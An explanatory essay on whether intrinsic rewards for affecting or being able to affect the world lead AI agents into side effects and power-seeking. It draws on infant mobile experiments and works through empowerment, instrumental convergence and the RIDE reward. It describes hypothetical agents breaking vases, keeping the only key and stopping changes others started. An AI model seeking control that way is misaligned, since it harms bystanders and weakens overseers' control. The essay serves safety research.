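# Do Built-in Drives to Change the Environment Cause Side Effects and Power-Seeking?

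## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An intrinsic reward is a score that an artificial agent earns from its own experience or abilities rather than from success at a task someone set. Researchers use these rewards to get agents to explore, practise skills and act even without a set task. Some intrinsic rewards are for affecting the agent's surroundings, or for being able to affect them. This is in tension with the goal of having agents leave their surroundings alone unless a task requires changing them.

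*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem of side effects with the example of a cleaning robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. Side effects are changes an agent causes that its task did not require and that people may not want. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because that route is slightly faster and its reward doesn't depend on the vase. If the robot also gets a bonus for having effects on the world, knocking the vase over earns reward too, because the spilled water, shards and wet carpet are a big effect.

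Real drives may or may not work like this simplified bonus. A second worry is that agents with such drives will gain or keep control over doors, tools or other people's options. We need to define some terms before we can test either worry.

### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) sets out its standard terms. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is still standing. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as rolling forward. After each action the state changes, sometimes partly by chance, and the robot receives a single number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means adjusting that rule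 to get more reward over the long run.

The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much the long run counts. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, so the agent's aim is to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward a hundred steps away keeps a bit over a third of its value when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but almost none when γ is 0.9.

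Suppose delivering the box earns a reward of 1, γ is 0.95, and the robot needs ten steps to go straight through the vase or twelve to go around it. The discounted reward is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, for the straight route and 0.95¹², about 0.54, for the longer one, so the robot breaks the vase for a gain of 0.06. A designer who had thought of the vase could prevent this with a small penalty for breaking it. But as Amodei and colleagues point out, the robot could do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

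If the vase is instead on a side table, so that visiting it adds two steps to the trip, the robot rewarded only for the box never goes near it. A robot with an effects bonus makes the detour whenever the discounted bonus exceeds about 0.06. This failure is different from carelessness, which can lead an agent to break things even when it has only the task reward. An experiment in which an agent with an intrinsic reward breaks things therefore doesn't show much until someone compares that agent with the same agent on the task reward alone.

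An *optimal* policy is the best possible one for a given reward, while a *learned* policy is whatever training produces. Learned policies can fall well short of optimal ones, so a theorem about optimal policies doesn't necessarily apply to a trained robot. A trained robot may also behave well only because it hasn't yet found the policy that gets the most reward.

### Why anyone adds an intrinsic reward

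The main reason is that task rewards are often too rare to learn from. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Aubret and colleagues use as an example, the player moves between rooms and earns reward only for finding an object or reaching the exit. A learner that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never gets that far. If a reward requires one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four choices at each, random play finds it about once in a trillion tries. Until the learner finds a reward, every policy scores zero, so it can't tell better policies from worse ones.

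Designers can try to fill the gap by hand, with small rewards for progress, but this takes expert knowledge and often produces unexpected errors. To reward a robot at each step for progress along the shortest path, the designer has to compute the shortest path, which is the problem the robot was supposed to solve. An intrinsic reward avoids this problem because the agent can receive it long before first succeeding at the task, and the same formula can work in a maze or an office. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, describes reinforcement learning as highly effective when rewards are dense, and counts a reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime and not hidden properties of the environment.

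The practice has spread to language models. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a penalty for observations from which the agent learns nothing new about its surroundings. INTUITOR, a method in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), trains a model with its own certainty as the only reward. The same survey warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherent text, and that carelessly mixing intrinsic and task rewards can distort what the model learns. Outside language models, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues trained simulated fruit flies with 20 different intrinsic rewards and no external reward in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), to see which reward best reproduced the movements and brain activity of real flies.

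An intrinsic motive is a motive to do something for its own sake. People often confuse this with an internal motive, which is one that comes from inside the person. *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2008) illustrates the difference with a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment has an external reason. A child who works to get a dream job has an internal reason, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who enjoys the homework has an intrinsic motive.

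For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan define the term by what goes into the reward. An intrinsic reward compares pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it got, regardless of what the information stands for. A drive to find surprising situations qualifies, but a drive to find food does not. Such a reward can depend on how much changed or whether the outcome was unexpected, but not on the fact that the changed object was somebody's vase.

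### Three reasons for seeking control

Suppose someone leaves a master key on a desk, and the cleaning robot picks it up and keeps it. There are three quite different explanations.

The robot's reward may go up simply because it can now open more doors, in which case control is rewarding in itself. One reward of this sort is empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's possible actions could influence what it later senses. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent locked in a small room has low empowerment and an agent with a key has more, and that agents that maximise empowerment will pick up keys without any external reward.

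The key may instead serve another goal, such as getting the mop out of a locked cupboard. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the usual terms for this distinction. An agent values a *final* goal for its own sake and pursues an *instrumental* goal because it helps with a final goal. Some instrumental goals, such as getting resources and information, help with a very wide range of final goals. This is called instrumental convergence, an idea that goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and it does not require a built-in desire for control. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, under a formal measure of how well an agent could do from a given state across many possible rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*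 (2026) challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments for catastrophe. It notes that writers often move from claiming that something would help an agent reach its goals to claiming that the agent will pursue it.

An agent can also gain control as a by-product of exploring. If the robot is rewarded for seeing unfamiliar things, and there are unfamiliar rooms behind the locked doors, it ends up with the key and access to the whole building, even though it isn't rewarded for having either. The key and the access may still be hard to take back.

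The three robots look alike, at least on the day they take the key. One rough way to tell them apart is to let each robot finish cleaning and see every room. The robot whose reward counts open options still has a reason to keep the key, but the explorer no longer does. The robot that needed the mop doesn't either, unless it expects to clean again. Most useful robots will expect that, so the test is less reliable for ongoing tasks.

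Some people think the distinction between wanting control and using it is even less clear. Alex Turner's post *Intrinsic power seeking* suggests that ordinary training might leave AI agents with a preference for power in its own right, on top of any instrumental drive. A commenter replied that the two looked like the same thing. The commenter argued that an agent that buys a little spare computing capacity "to be safe", without knowing what for, resembles a person buying insurance, and that every agent has to stop deliberating at some point and act. Another reader sent part of this objection to Turner and posted a paraphrase of his answer, which was that the behaviour he had in mind serves no larger plan. Turner and the commenter disagree about the preference an agent ends up with after training. Whether the reward itself includes control is a simpler question, because the designer decides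 it, and it is the place to start for drives like empowerment.

### Four kinds of drive

Drives that push an agent to act on the world differ in what they pay for, and the vase brings the differences out.

*Impact rewards* depend on how much an action actually changes the environment. If an agent breaks a vase, the reward reflects the size of the difference between the intact vase and the pieces. These rewards most closely match what the psychologist Robert White called *effectance*, the motive to have effects on one's surroundings. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady et al., 2025) pairs effectance with an impact reward that also shrinks as the resulting situation becomes familiar.

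*Curiosity* rewards learning, whether the formula measures it as surprise, better predictions or information gained. A curious robot can get some reward the first time a vase falls. If the reward tracks improvement in prediction, the robot gets very little when a tenth identical vase falls.

*Competence drives* reward an agent for getting better at reaching goals, including goals it sets itself. A robot that practises lifting the vase may well drop and break it, but the drive doesn't reward the breakage unless breaking vases is the goal the robot is practising.

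An *empowerment* drive rewards the agent for what it could do, whether or not it does it. The vase may even be safer under this drive, because once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer choose between breaking it and leaving it. Amodei and colleagues observe that a *penalty* on empowerment could lead a robot to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. By the same logic, a reward for empowerment gives the robot some reason to keep the vase whole and within reach.

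Other researchers divide the field differently. Oudeyer and Kaplan separate rewards based on knowledge, on competence and on the immediate structure of sensations. Kutscher and colleagues use curiosity, entropy (variety of experience) and competency, with empowerment under competency, but they offer these categories as a way to organise the field and don't claim strict boundaries between them. Lintunen and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "competence": causing effects, using a skill, performing well and growing more capable. They illustrate using a skill with a reward derived from empowerment. Keeping empowerment separate from mastery is useful when the question is about power, because an agent can improve at a task without gaining any control over its surroundings, and it can gain control, for instance by picking up a key, without improving at anything.

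Different reward formulas can favour the same behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches the display off. Playing keeps the display active, responding to button presses with partly random digits and colours. Inspecting yields strictly better evidence about the machine. Yet the policies that earn the most reward for surprise, with any discount factor below 1, all choose to play, because the random display stays hard to predict for ever. The policies that earn the most empowerment also choose to play, because the buttons keep working. This choice therefore would not reveal which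 reward the agent was maximising, and neither reward produced the informative experience that designers usually add it for.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about these drives can be put as an argument with five premises.

1. Some agents receive reward for having effects on the world, or for being able to have them.
2. The behaviour that earns most of this reward changes things that nobody asked to have changed.
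3. Low-impact objectives, which subtract a penalty from the task reward when an agent changes the world more than the task needs, penalise those changes.
4. The same behaviour gains or keeps control at the expense of other people or other agents.
5. Ordinary design choices do not remove the problem.

Premises 1 to 3 lead to the conclusion that such a drive conflicts with leaving the world undisturbed, and premises 1 and 4 lead to the claim about power. Either conclusion can hold without the other. A robot can smash every vase in the building without gaining control over anything, or it can take the only key and leave every other object where it was. Premise 5 is needed to extend both conclusions from examples on paper to agents that people would actually build.

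Premise 1 covers actual and potential effects together, although an agent could have many of one and few of the other. Premise 2 concerns the behaviour that earns *most* of the reward, so a single broken or intact vase can neither prove nor refute it. It also allows for changes that people may welcome. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) presents simulations in which an empowerment reward leads an agent to build structure into its surroundings. Whether that counts as damage depends on who else lives there.

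Premise 3 depends on the penalty's *baseline*, the state of the world with which the actual one is compared, even though the premise looks like a matter of definition. If the baseline is how things stood at the start, a robot avoids the penalty partly by stopping other people from moving the furniture. A penalty can therefore miss the changes that premise 2 is about, or apply to the wrong ones.

The important words in premise 4 are "at the expense of". Taking the only key deprives other people of access, which copying it would not do. The premise also specifies the drive as the cause. If a robot with no intrinsic reward would also have taken the key to reach the mop, then taking it is evidence about instrumental power-seeking but little evidence about the drive.

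The ordinary choices in premise 5 include making the bonus small relative to the task reward, letting it fade as things become familiar, switching it off after training, and subtracting a penalty for side effects. Each has settings that someone has to get right. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes how, in environments where small disturbances spread, weighting the penalty heavily can make the agent do nothing at all, while weighting it lightly can let the side effects come back.

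## Infants' drive to have effects on the world

Psychologists first proposed a drive to have effects in animals and children, decades before anyone built one into a robot. In the 1930s and 1940s, the leading theory of motivation in psychology was Clark Hull's. According to Psych Web's *Competence motivation*, Hull's theory held that all motivation came down to reducing uncomfortable tension such as hunger and thirst. Psychoanalytic theory centred on sex and aggression instead, according to Harvard University's *Robert Winthrop White*. In *Motivation reconsidered*, White (1959) argued that neither theory could explain why well-fed, comfortable animals and children spend so much time exploring and playing.

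### White's case for effectance

Wikiversity's *Effectance motivation* (2021) lists the older explanations of play that White rejected. One is that exploring makes up a bodily deficit, as eating does, but a monkey that has just eaten will still work at a mechanical puzzle, which meets no bodily need. Another is that handling objects is rewarding only because it once went together with food, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement. A habit learned this way should fade when the food stops coming, but children keep playing for years without being rewarded with food. A third is that exploring a strange place relieves anxiety about it. This fits a nervous animal looking for a way out, but frightened animals tend to explore less, and children play most freely when they feel safe.

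White's alternative was effectance, which he thought of as a motive that doesn't serve hunger, fear or any other drive. Its reward is a feeling of efficacy, which comes from acting and seeing something happen as a result. An infant who drops a spoon from a high chair, watches it land and drops it again slightly to the left gets that feeling each time. Robert Woodworth had already written about the "pleasure of being a cause" in 1918, as Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) point out.

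White distinguishes competence, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings, from effectance, the motive to have effects on them. A child builds up competence slowly, over years of play, and effectance keeps the child playing. A child who drops a spoon to see it fall also learns about gravity, grip and how parents react. Competence helps an animal survive, which would explain why evolution favoured the motive, but the child doesn't need to know that and pursues effects as a final goal. Similarly, a designer might give a robot a bonus for having effects in the hope that it will pick up useful skills, but the robot would then be pursuing the effects themselves.

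White also thought that the motive weakens once a situation has no new possibilities to explore. A bonus based only on the size of a change doesn't weaken in this way, so a robot with such a bonus could keep dropping spoons indefinitely.

A word like "effectance" may not explain much. Saying that children play because they have a drive to play is uninformative unless someone can say how the drive works. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* makes this criticism of constructs such as the need for competence, and calls for researchers to "unpack the black box". Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Self-Determination Theory via computational modelling*, use competence as a test case for turning verbal theories of motivation into computational models. Several groups have already built such models of one infant behaviour, kicking at a mobile.

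### Kicking at a mobile

*Making the World Behave* (Sen and Gredebäck, 2021) describes how the experiment began at home, when Carolyn Rovee-Collier was trying to study for her dissertation exams while her six-week-old son cried. She tied the silk belt of her dress to his foot and to the mobile over his crib, so that the mobile moved when he kicked. He kicked more while the belt was attached and stopped when it wasn't. A reviewer of the resulting research objected that this was "something a cockroach could learn".

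The published version, Rovee and Rovee (1969), tested 18 infants aged 9 to 12 weeks. *The coordination dynamics of mobile conjugate reinforcement* (Kelso and Fuchs, 2016) describes the set-up. Each infant lay under a bright mobile with seven to ten wooden figures, which knocked together when they moved. In the first and last phases the infant could only watch. In the middle phase a silk cord connected the infant's ankle to the bar holding the mobile, so harder kicks produced more movement and noise. Within five minutes these infants were kicking three times as often as a control group. The control infants also had a cord on their ankles and got the same sights, sounds and tugs, but their own kicking didn't produce them.

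The control group matters because a moving mobile might make babies kick more simply by exciting them. Jean Piaget had seen his two-month-old son wave at toys connected to his arms, and took the waving for an expression of joy. Later experiments made this explanation hard to believe, because general excitement would have moved all four limbs. Sen and Gredebäck report that infants moved only the tied leg more, and switched legs when the experimenters moved the ribbon to the other one.

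The best-known evidence that infants enjoy this control comes from Watson and Ramey (1972), who had two-month-olds spend ten minutes a day with a mobile at home for two weeks. Some infants could turn the mobile by pressing their heads against a pressure-sensing pillow. These infants pressed more often as the days went by, and their mothers reported a great deal of smiling and cooing. Infants whose mobiles turned on their own, or didn't turn at all, showed no such increase. *Response-Contingent Stimulation as a Treatment for Developmental Failure in Infancy* describes an eight-month-old girl at the developmental level of a six-week-old. As she learned to turn a mobile by kicking a similar pillow, she began smiling at it and at her mother for the first time. But she was only one child and was also getting unusual attention, and the mothers in the earlier study knew what their babies' mobiles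 did, which may have influenced their reports.

The basic kicking effect is less well established than its fame suggests. *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm* (Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reviews attempts to reproduce it in laboratories, where researchers can control conditions better than in a family's home. Some of these studies excluded most of their infants. One kept 54 and rejected 153, and common reasons in that series of experiments included crying, finger-sucking, rolling over and drowsiness. Some experiments also exclude infants who fail to learn, which makes learning look more common than it is.

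An earlier study by the same group kept nearly all its participants, 104 infants aged four, six and eight months, and found only weak effects. Infants who controlled a cartoon face on a screen did not move their arms significantly more overall than infants who saw the face move independently of their movements. But they increased their activity faster, and they moved the arm that controlled the face more than the other arm. To make the link easier to notice, the researchers then put bracelets with lights and sounds on the wrists of six-month-olds. A sharp movement of one arm set off both bracelets. When the researchers analysed the movements in ten-second slices, they found an effect within the first minute.

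More recent reviews are similarly cautious. *Detection of Sensorimotor Contingencies in Infants* (Jacquey, Fagard and colleagues, 2020) suggests that babies may not be equally sensitive to every link between action and effect. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) counts two findings as reliable: infants of five to six months move the limb connected to the mobile more than their other limbs, and infants who control the mobile move more than infants who get similar stimulation without control. So there is an effect to explain, at least in babies about six months old, but it is modest and takes some care to produce.

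### Losing control

If control is rewarding, losing it should upset an infant. Two papers from around 1990 tested this, each with 80 infants (20 each at two, four, six and eight months). In Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis's *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy*, 48 of the infants could pull an arm to set off a burst of pictures and sound. The other 32 were *yoked* controls, meaning each received the stimulation another infant had produced, regardless of what its own arm was doing. Pulling rose significantly among the infants who had control.

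The experimenters then stopped the pictures and sound. *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants* (Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan, 1990) reports that infants who had controlled the pictures and sound showed more expressions of anger when they lost that control.

An infant who controlled the pictures in this experiment loses both the pictures and the ability to produce them. A yoked infant loses only the pictures, so the difference between the groups' reactions is the evidence about control. A cleaner test would keep showing the pictures and cut only their connection to the infant's arm. Researchers have also long disputed whether a particular facial configuration in a young infant shows a particular emotion, so "anger" may be too specific a word for the reaction.

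Some infants also respond to a disconnected mobile by kicking harder for a while before they give up, which psychologists call an *extinction burst*. This looks a little like trying to hold on to control, which is the behaviour behind the worry about power-seeking. But the infants can't do anything to secure their control beforehand, and the burst soon passes. Spisak and colleagues also warn that many experiments don't find extinction bursts.

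### What the infants are after

An infant who kicks at a mobile may like watching it move, may like being the one who moves it, or may be trying to find out how it works. These motives correspond to very different rewards in a machine, so it would be useful to know which one drives the kicking.

The simplest of these explanations is that infants like seeing the mobile move, and the usual control group doesn't rule it out. Control infants see plenty of movement, but they can't get more by kicking. An infant who cared only about seeing the mobile move would still learn to kick when tied to it, for the same reason that a rat learns to press a lever for food.

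Zaadnoordijk and colleagues (2018) showed that a simple mechanism can produce this behavior, using a simulated "babybot" with four limbs. According to Spisak and colleagues, each limb could be at the top, middle or bottom of its range, and could move up, move down or hold still. The babybot repeated movements that had been followed by a sensory effect. It did not represent cause and effect or make predictions, yet it came to move the connected limb more than the others, over a time course much like that of real infants. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues concluded that extra kicking is not enough to show that an infant has a sense of agency, meaning an awareness that its own actions cause what happens.

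Kelso and Fuchs removed even the reward. In their model the infant's leg and the mobile are two oscillators, like a pair of connected pendulums. A variable δ (delta) sets how fast the leg swings, and it changes according to

dδ/dt = ay² − κδ

where y is the position of the mobile. The first term raises the kicking rate when the mobile swings widely, and the second lets it sink back when the mobile is still. Faster kicks swing the mobile further, which speeds up the kicks again until the two terms balance. The feedback loop accounts for the rise in kicking without any mention of wanting or learning.

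If the equation applied unchanged when someone else moved the mobile, y² would grow and the infant would kick faster. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tested this with 16 infants aged three to four months, using motion-capture cameras to track their feet and the mobile. The infants first lay under a still mobile, then watched an experimenter move it, then controlled it through ribbons on one foot, and finally were disconnected from it again. When the experimenter moved the mobile, the infants' foot movement instead fell by 34%. Kelso and Fuchs's model can fit this result if the parameter a, which they describe as linking the mobile's motion to what the infant feels in its legs, drops when the infant isn't causing the motion. But then a stands in for the infant's ability to tell whether it is causing the motion, so the model assumes the ability it was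 meant to explain.

The fall in movement counts against the idea that a moving mobile simply excites babies. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they like the moving mobile, since babies often go still when something has their attention. During tethering, the infants tended to alternate between moving for about three seconds and pausing for about two. Sloan and colleagues see the pauses as informative, because an infant who never stopped kicking could not rule out that the mobile was moving for some other reason.

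When the ribbons came off, the infants moved their feet about 10.3 metres a minute, as much as in their most active minute of controlling the mobile (10.1) and far more than when the experimenter moved it (6.1). Sloan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the infants expected the mobile to respond and were trying to make it move again. That's plausible, but all the infants went through the phases in the same order, so some may have become more restless as the session went on. The study found no significant drop in movement, but with 16 infants it could have missed one.

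The infants also differed a lot. One boy sharply increased his kicking after about 95 seconds of control, as if he had suddenly caught on, while one girl was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. Both met the usual standard for having noticed the link, a 50% increase over their starting rate. In Scientific American's *How Do Babies Realize They Can Influence the World?*, Kelso and a co-author mention an infant who doubled her activity, which would have counted as a success by number of kicks, but didn't show the other signs of discovery.

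The babybot doesn't produce an extinction burst, so the burst might be evidence of something more than simple reinforcement. *From movement to action*, an EEG study by Zaadnoordijk's group, looked for the burst in infants of three to four and a half months. The burst in the connected limb was stronger in infants whose brain signals showed a violated expectation when the effects stopped than in infants without that signal. This fits the idea that some infants had learned what their movements caused, though others of the same age showed little sign of it. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*, from 2026, describes the debate over how to measure agency at this age as still open.

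#### Stopping the mobile

Researchers can separate a liking for movement from a liking for influence by reversing the usual connection between an infant's limb and a mobile. Xu and Triesch (2026), in *Infants and Mobiles*, simulated a mobile that moves by itself and stops when the infant moves a particular limb. An infant who wants to see movement should keep that limb still, while one who wants to have an effect should move it.

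Their model scores each action by how much it shifts the range of likely outcomes:

C(m | a) = W₂( p(m | a), p(m) )

Here p(m) is the overall probability distribution of the mobile's movement m, and p(m | a) is the distribution when the infant takes action a. W₂, the Wasserstein-2 distance, measures how far one distribution must shift to become the other. Suppose the mobile moves by 5 units whenever the infant kicks and not at all otherwise. If the infant kicks a fifth of the time, the score for kicking is 5 × √0.8, or about 4.5. If it kicks nine tenths of the time, the score is 5 × √0.1, or about 1.6, and if it kicks constantly, the score is zero. An action's influence can be measured only if the infant sometimes doesn't take it, which is also why the pauses in Sloan and colleagues' experiment might matter. For each limb, the model averages the scores for moving it and for keeping it still,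 and it moves the limbs with the highest averages most.

Because the score is a distance, an action that stops the mobile can score as highly as one that starts it. In the reversed simulation, the model learned to move the connected limb more, while Xu and Triesch's copy of the babybot moved it less and the other limbs more. The copy becomes more likely to repeat a movement when the mobile moves afterwards and less likely when it doesn't.

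Nobody has yet run the reversed experiment on infants, so existing data can't settle this difference between the two models. Xu and Triesch reproduced the extinction burst by adding a term for surprise, but they chose the term's weight to fit infant data, which makes the match less impressive. They also didn't simulate a mobile that moves independently of the infant, which is the control condition that most of the infant work depends on.

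The reversed case is the most useful result here for understanding machines, because a robot with a reward like Xu and Triesch's score would have as much reason to stop a ceiling fan as to start it. A reward for influence can therefore lead a robot to interfere by stopping changes that others started, even if it never breaks anything.

#### Something to learn

Perhaps influence appeals to infants only while they are still learning how it works. György Gergely and John Watson proposed in the 1990s that infants' preferences change at around three months. Before then, infants seek out things that respond perfectly to their movements, which in practice means their own bodies. Afterwards, they prefer things that respond often but not always, as parents do. On this account, the early preference helps babies learn what belongs to their own bodies, and the later one turns them towards other people.

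In *Detection of intermodal proprioceptive visual contingency*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) gave five-month-olds a choice between live video of their own kicking legs and video of legs that moved independently of theirs. The infants looked longer at the legs they didn't control, so they could evidently tell the two apart and found the picture they controlled perfectly less interesting. But looking isn't the same as wanting to act, and the six-month-olds in the bracelet study still moved more when one arm reliably set off lights and sounds.

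Watson later worked with Nicholas Butko and Javier Movellan on a model that treats the baby as an experimenter. Spisak and colleagues describe the simulated baby as choosing actions that reduce its uncertainty about whether it is dealing with a responsive partner. The best strategy is to act, wait for a response, and act again. Tcaci Popescu and colleagues cite evidence that ten-month-olds do much the same with a simple robot, timing their babbling and pauses in a way well suited to finding out whether it responds.

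Spisak and colleagues built a different learner, which gets no reward for moving the mobile. It keeps a table of how interesting each pattern of limb movement is. At each step it tries the most interesting pattern and predicts what the mobile will do. The pattern becomes more interesting if the prediction is wrong and less interesting if it is right. The learner moved the connected limb more, as infants do, and sometimes produced an extinction burst. It stopped matching infants when the researchers removed prediction, exploration or the random noise in its muscle control. The noise probably matters because it keeps the results of kicking a little unpredictable, so a robot with precise motors might lose interest much sooner.

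Spisak and colleagues stress that their model is not reinforcement learning. Xu and Triesch doubt that this makes much difference, because choosing what a network should minimise is a lot like choosing a reward. They seem to be right about the model's behaviour, since the interest table pushes it towards surprising actions, as a curiosity reward would.

Rovee-Collier's memory experiments are a problem for the view that infants act only to learn. Sen and Gredebäck describe how infants who had trained on a mobile over several days kicked at it again a week later, and told it apart from a new one. Researchers use this renewed kicking as proof that infants remember. But infants who wanted only to learn something new should have found a mobile they had already mastered rather dull, and a new one more attractive.

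On balance, the evidence suggests that infants care about the link between their actions and the effects, and don't just enjoy seeing things move. The evidence isn't strong, because the simplest rival explanation, the babybot, also accounts for the most reliable findings. It's harder to say how much of the appeal comes from learning about the link, since nearly every experiment gives infants a new link and measures only their first few minutes with it.

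Another approach is to let infants use control to get something and see how flexibly they use it. In *Infants in Control*, Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier studies tested responses to contingency but neglected control itself. They showed 45 infants aged 6 to 10 months pictures hidden under a plain surface, which the infants could "scratch" away by moving their eyes over the screen. Infants are good at moving their eyes, so this method can reveal what they are trying to do even if their limbs are weak or clumsy. But the reward is a picture, so the infants could be using control without valuing control itself. A more direct test is to let children choose between the same stimulation with and without control. An early attempt with infants and preschoolers found no preference for control, although the children may not have been able to tell the two options apart.

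### Adults in a creative game

Studies of adults can reveal preferences that are hard to infer from a baby's kicks. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) studied 29,493 players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with four elements and combine them in pairs to make up to 720 objects. The researchers compared players' choices with models of what the players might be trying to achieve. Players tried to make combinations that worked, but they also favoured objects that would let them make many more objects later. The researchers identify this second preference with a simplified form of empowerment, based on what each object makes possible.

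This preference disappeared in a version of the game whose objects had no recognisable meaning, so players had evidently been using what they knew about the world. Someone who knows what metal is can guess that it will be useful for making other things, but they can't guess this from an abstract symbol. An agent with a better model of the world can therefore act more effectively on a drive for future options, because it can better tell which objects provide them.

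It isn't clear that these players valued options for their own sake. The point of the game is to make objects, so anyone who wants to do well should prefer objects that lead to more of them. The players may have been like the robot that keeps the key because it needs the mop. Researchers could test this by giving players one last move that earns nothing and checking whether they still choose the object with the most possibilities. The game is also unusually harmless, because nothing gets used up or broken and one player's gains take nothing from the others.

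### From infants to machines

Roboticists have borrowed a good deal from this research. Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, argue that robots can't learn on their own unless they are sensitive to the link between their actions and the results. Infants' habit of acting, pausing and acting again also applies readily to robots, since any learner needs to know what happens when it does nothing.

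A robot with a similar drive would lack the limits that keep a baby's in check. Babies get bored and tired, and they cry or fall asleep. Sloan and colleagues planned up to six minutes of tethered play, and the average infant managed about four and a half. Rovee-Collier thought that infants kicked with only the connected leg to save energy. A robot on mains power can run all night and doesn't have the same reason to save energy.

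In simulations of this drive, the designers had to add restraint by hand. Spisak and colleagues' model is penalized for straying from a preferred level of activity. Xu and Triesch's model learns more and more slowly until it stops, which they compare to an infant's fading engagement. Neither restraint follows from the drive itself, so a designer who chooses to copy only the drive gets an agent unlike any infant described in the studies.

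Babies are also weak, and adults choose what they can reach. A three-month-old couldn't kick hard enough to break Rovee-Collier's mobile, and it came to rest when the kicking stopped. An experiment like this can show that an infant acts to have effects, but it can't show how much lasting change the infant would cause if it could, because the experimenters have made lasting change impossible. Parents also limit what infants can change at home, for example by moving a vase to a higher shelf, but a robot with the same drive and a longer arm could still reach it.

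## Rewards for causing change and for mastering goals

Impact rewards are the kind of drive closest to effectance. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020) introduced the best-known one, *RIDE* ("rewarding impact-driven exploration"). Its formula is simple enough to work through by hand, and later impact rewards mostly change one part of it at a time.

### How RIDE works

After each action, the agent receives

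r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. φ(s) is a list of numbers that describes the state, which a neural network computes from what the agent observes. The top of the fraction is the straight-line distance between the two descriptions. N(s′) is the number of times the agent has been in the new state during the current episode, which is one run from a fresh start to the next reset. The agent gets the full distance as its reward on the first visit, when N is 1, and half the distance on the fourth.

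Most of the design concerns φ, because comparing raw images would make a flickering lamp look like a large impact. Raileanu and Rocktäschel therefore train φ with a method from earlier research on curiosity, which uses two more networks. One predicts the agent's action from the descriptions before and after a step. The other predicts the next description from the current description and the action. Training adjusts φ until both networks predict well. The lamp's flicker doesn't help predict the action, so φ tends to leave it out. The reward is not used to train φ. If it were, the agent could get more reward by pushing its descriptions further apart, without changing anything in the world.

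This method filters out kinds of things, but it doesn't check who caused a particular change. If the agent can open doors, φ will describe doors, and the distance will also be large when somebody else opens one. A robot standing in a busy doorway could therefore earn reward from people coming and going. But RIDE gives an agent less reason to stop a ceiling fan than Xu and Triesch's score does, because it compares only the states before and after each action. The agent is rewarded once for stopping the fan, and the still fan adds no reward afterwards.

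Raileanu and Rocktäschel ran most of their tests in MiniGrid, a set of simulated mazes with doors, keys, balls and boxes, whose layout changed with every episode. In a seven-room maze, the agent trained with RIDE received an average reward of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. Two comparison agents, one rewarded for prediction error and the other for novelty, each received nearly the same reward for all three actions. In a harder maze, with locked doors and keys hidden in boxes, RIDE's rewards favored interacting with objects much less strongly, with 0.0005 for opening a door, 0.0004 for picking up a key or ball, and 0.0003 for other actions.

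Doors probably do so well partly because a MiniGrid agent stays in place when it opens one. The door is then the only evidence of what the agent did, so φ has to describe it. A robot arm's movement is enough to show which action it took, so φ could describe the arm in detail and leave out the vase that the arm hit.

### Walking, a door and a vase

Suppose a robot stands within reach of a door and a vase. The invented distances are 1 for stepping onto a new square, 3 for opening or closing the door, and 8 for breaking the vase, tipping it over without breaking it, or standing it up again. The robot has ten actions, and nothing is discounted.

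| What the robot does with ten actions | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Walks onto ten new squares | 10.0 |
| Opens and closes the door | 17.6 |
| Breaks the vase, then opens and closes the door | 24.4 |
| Tips the vase over and stands it up | 47.0 |

Opening the door for the first time earns 3. Closing it returns the robot to a state it has already been in, so that earns 3/√2, or about 2.1. Opening it again earns the same amount. By the tenth action, the reward falls to 1.2. The formula includes the visit count to produce this decline. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed the count, their agent went back and forth between two states and saw at most ten different states in an episode, compared with about a hundred for the full version.

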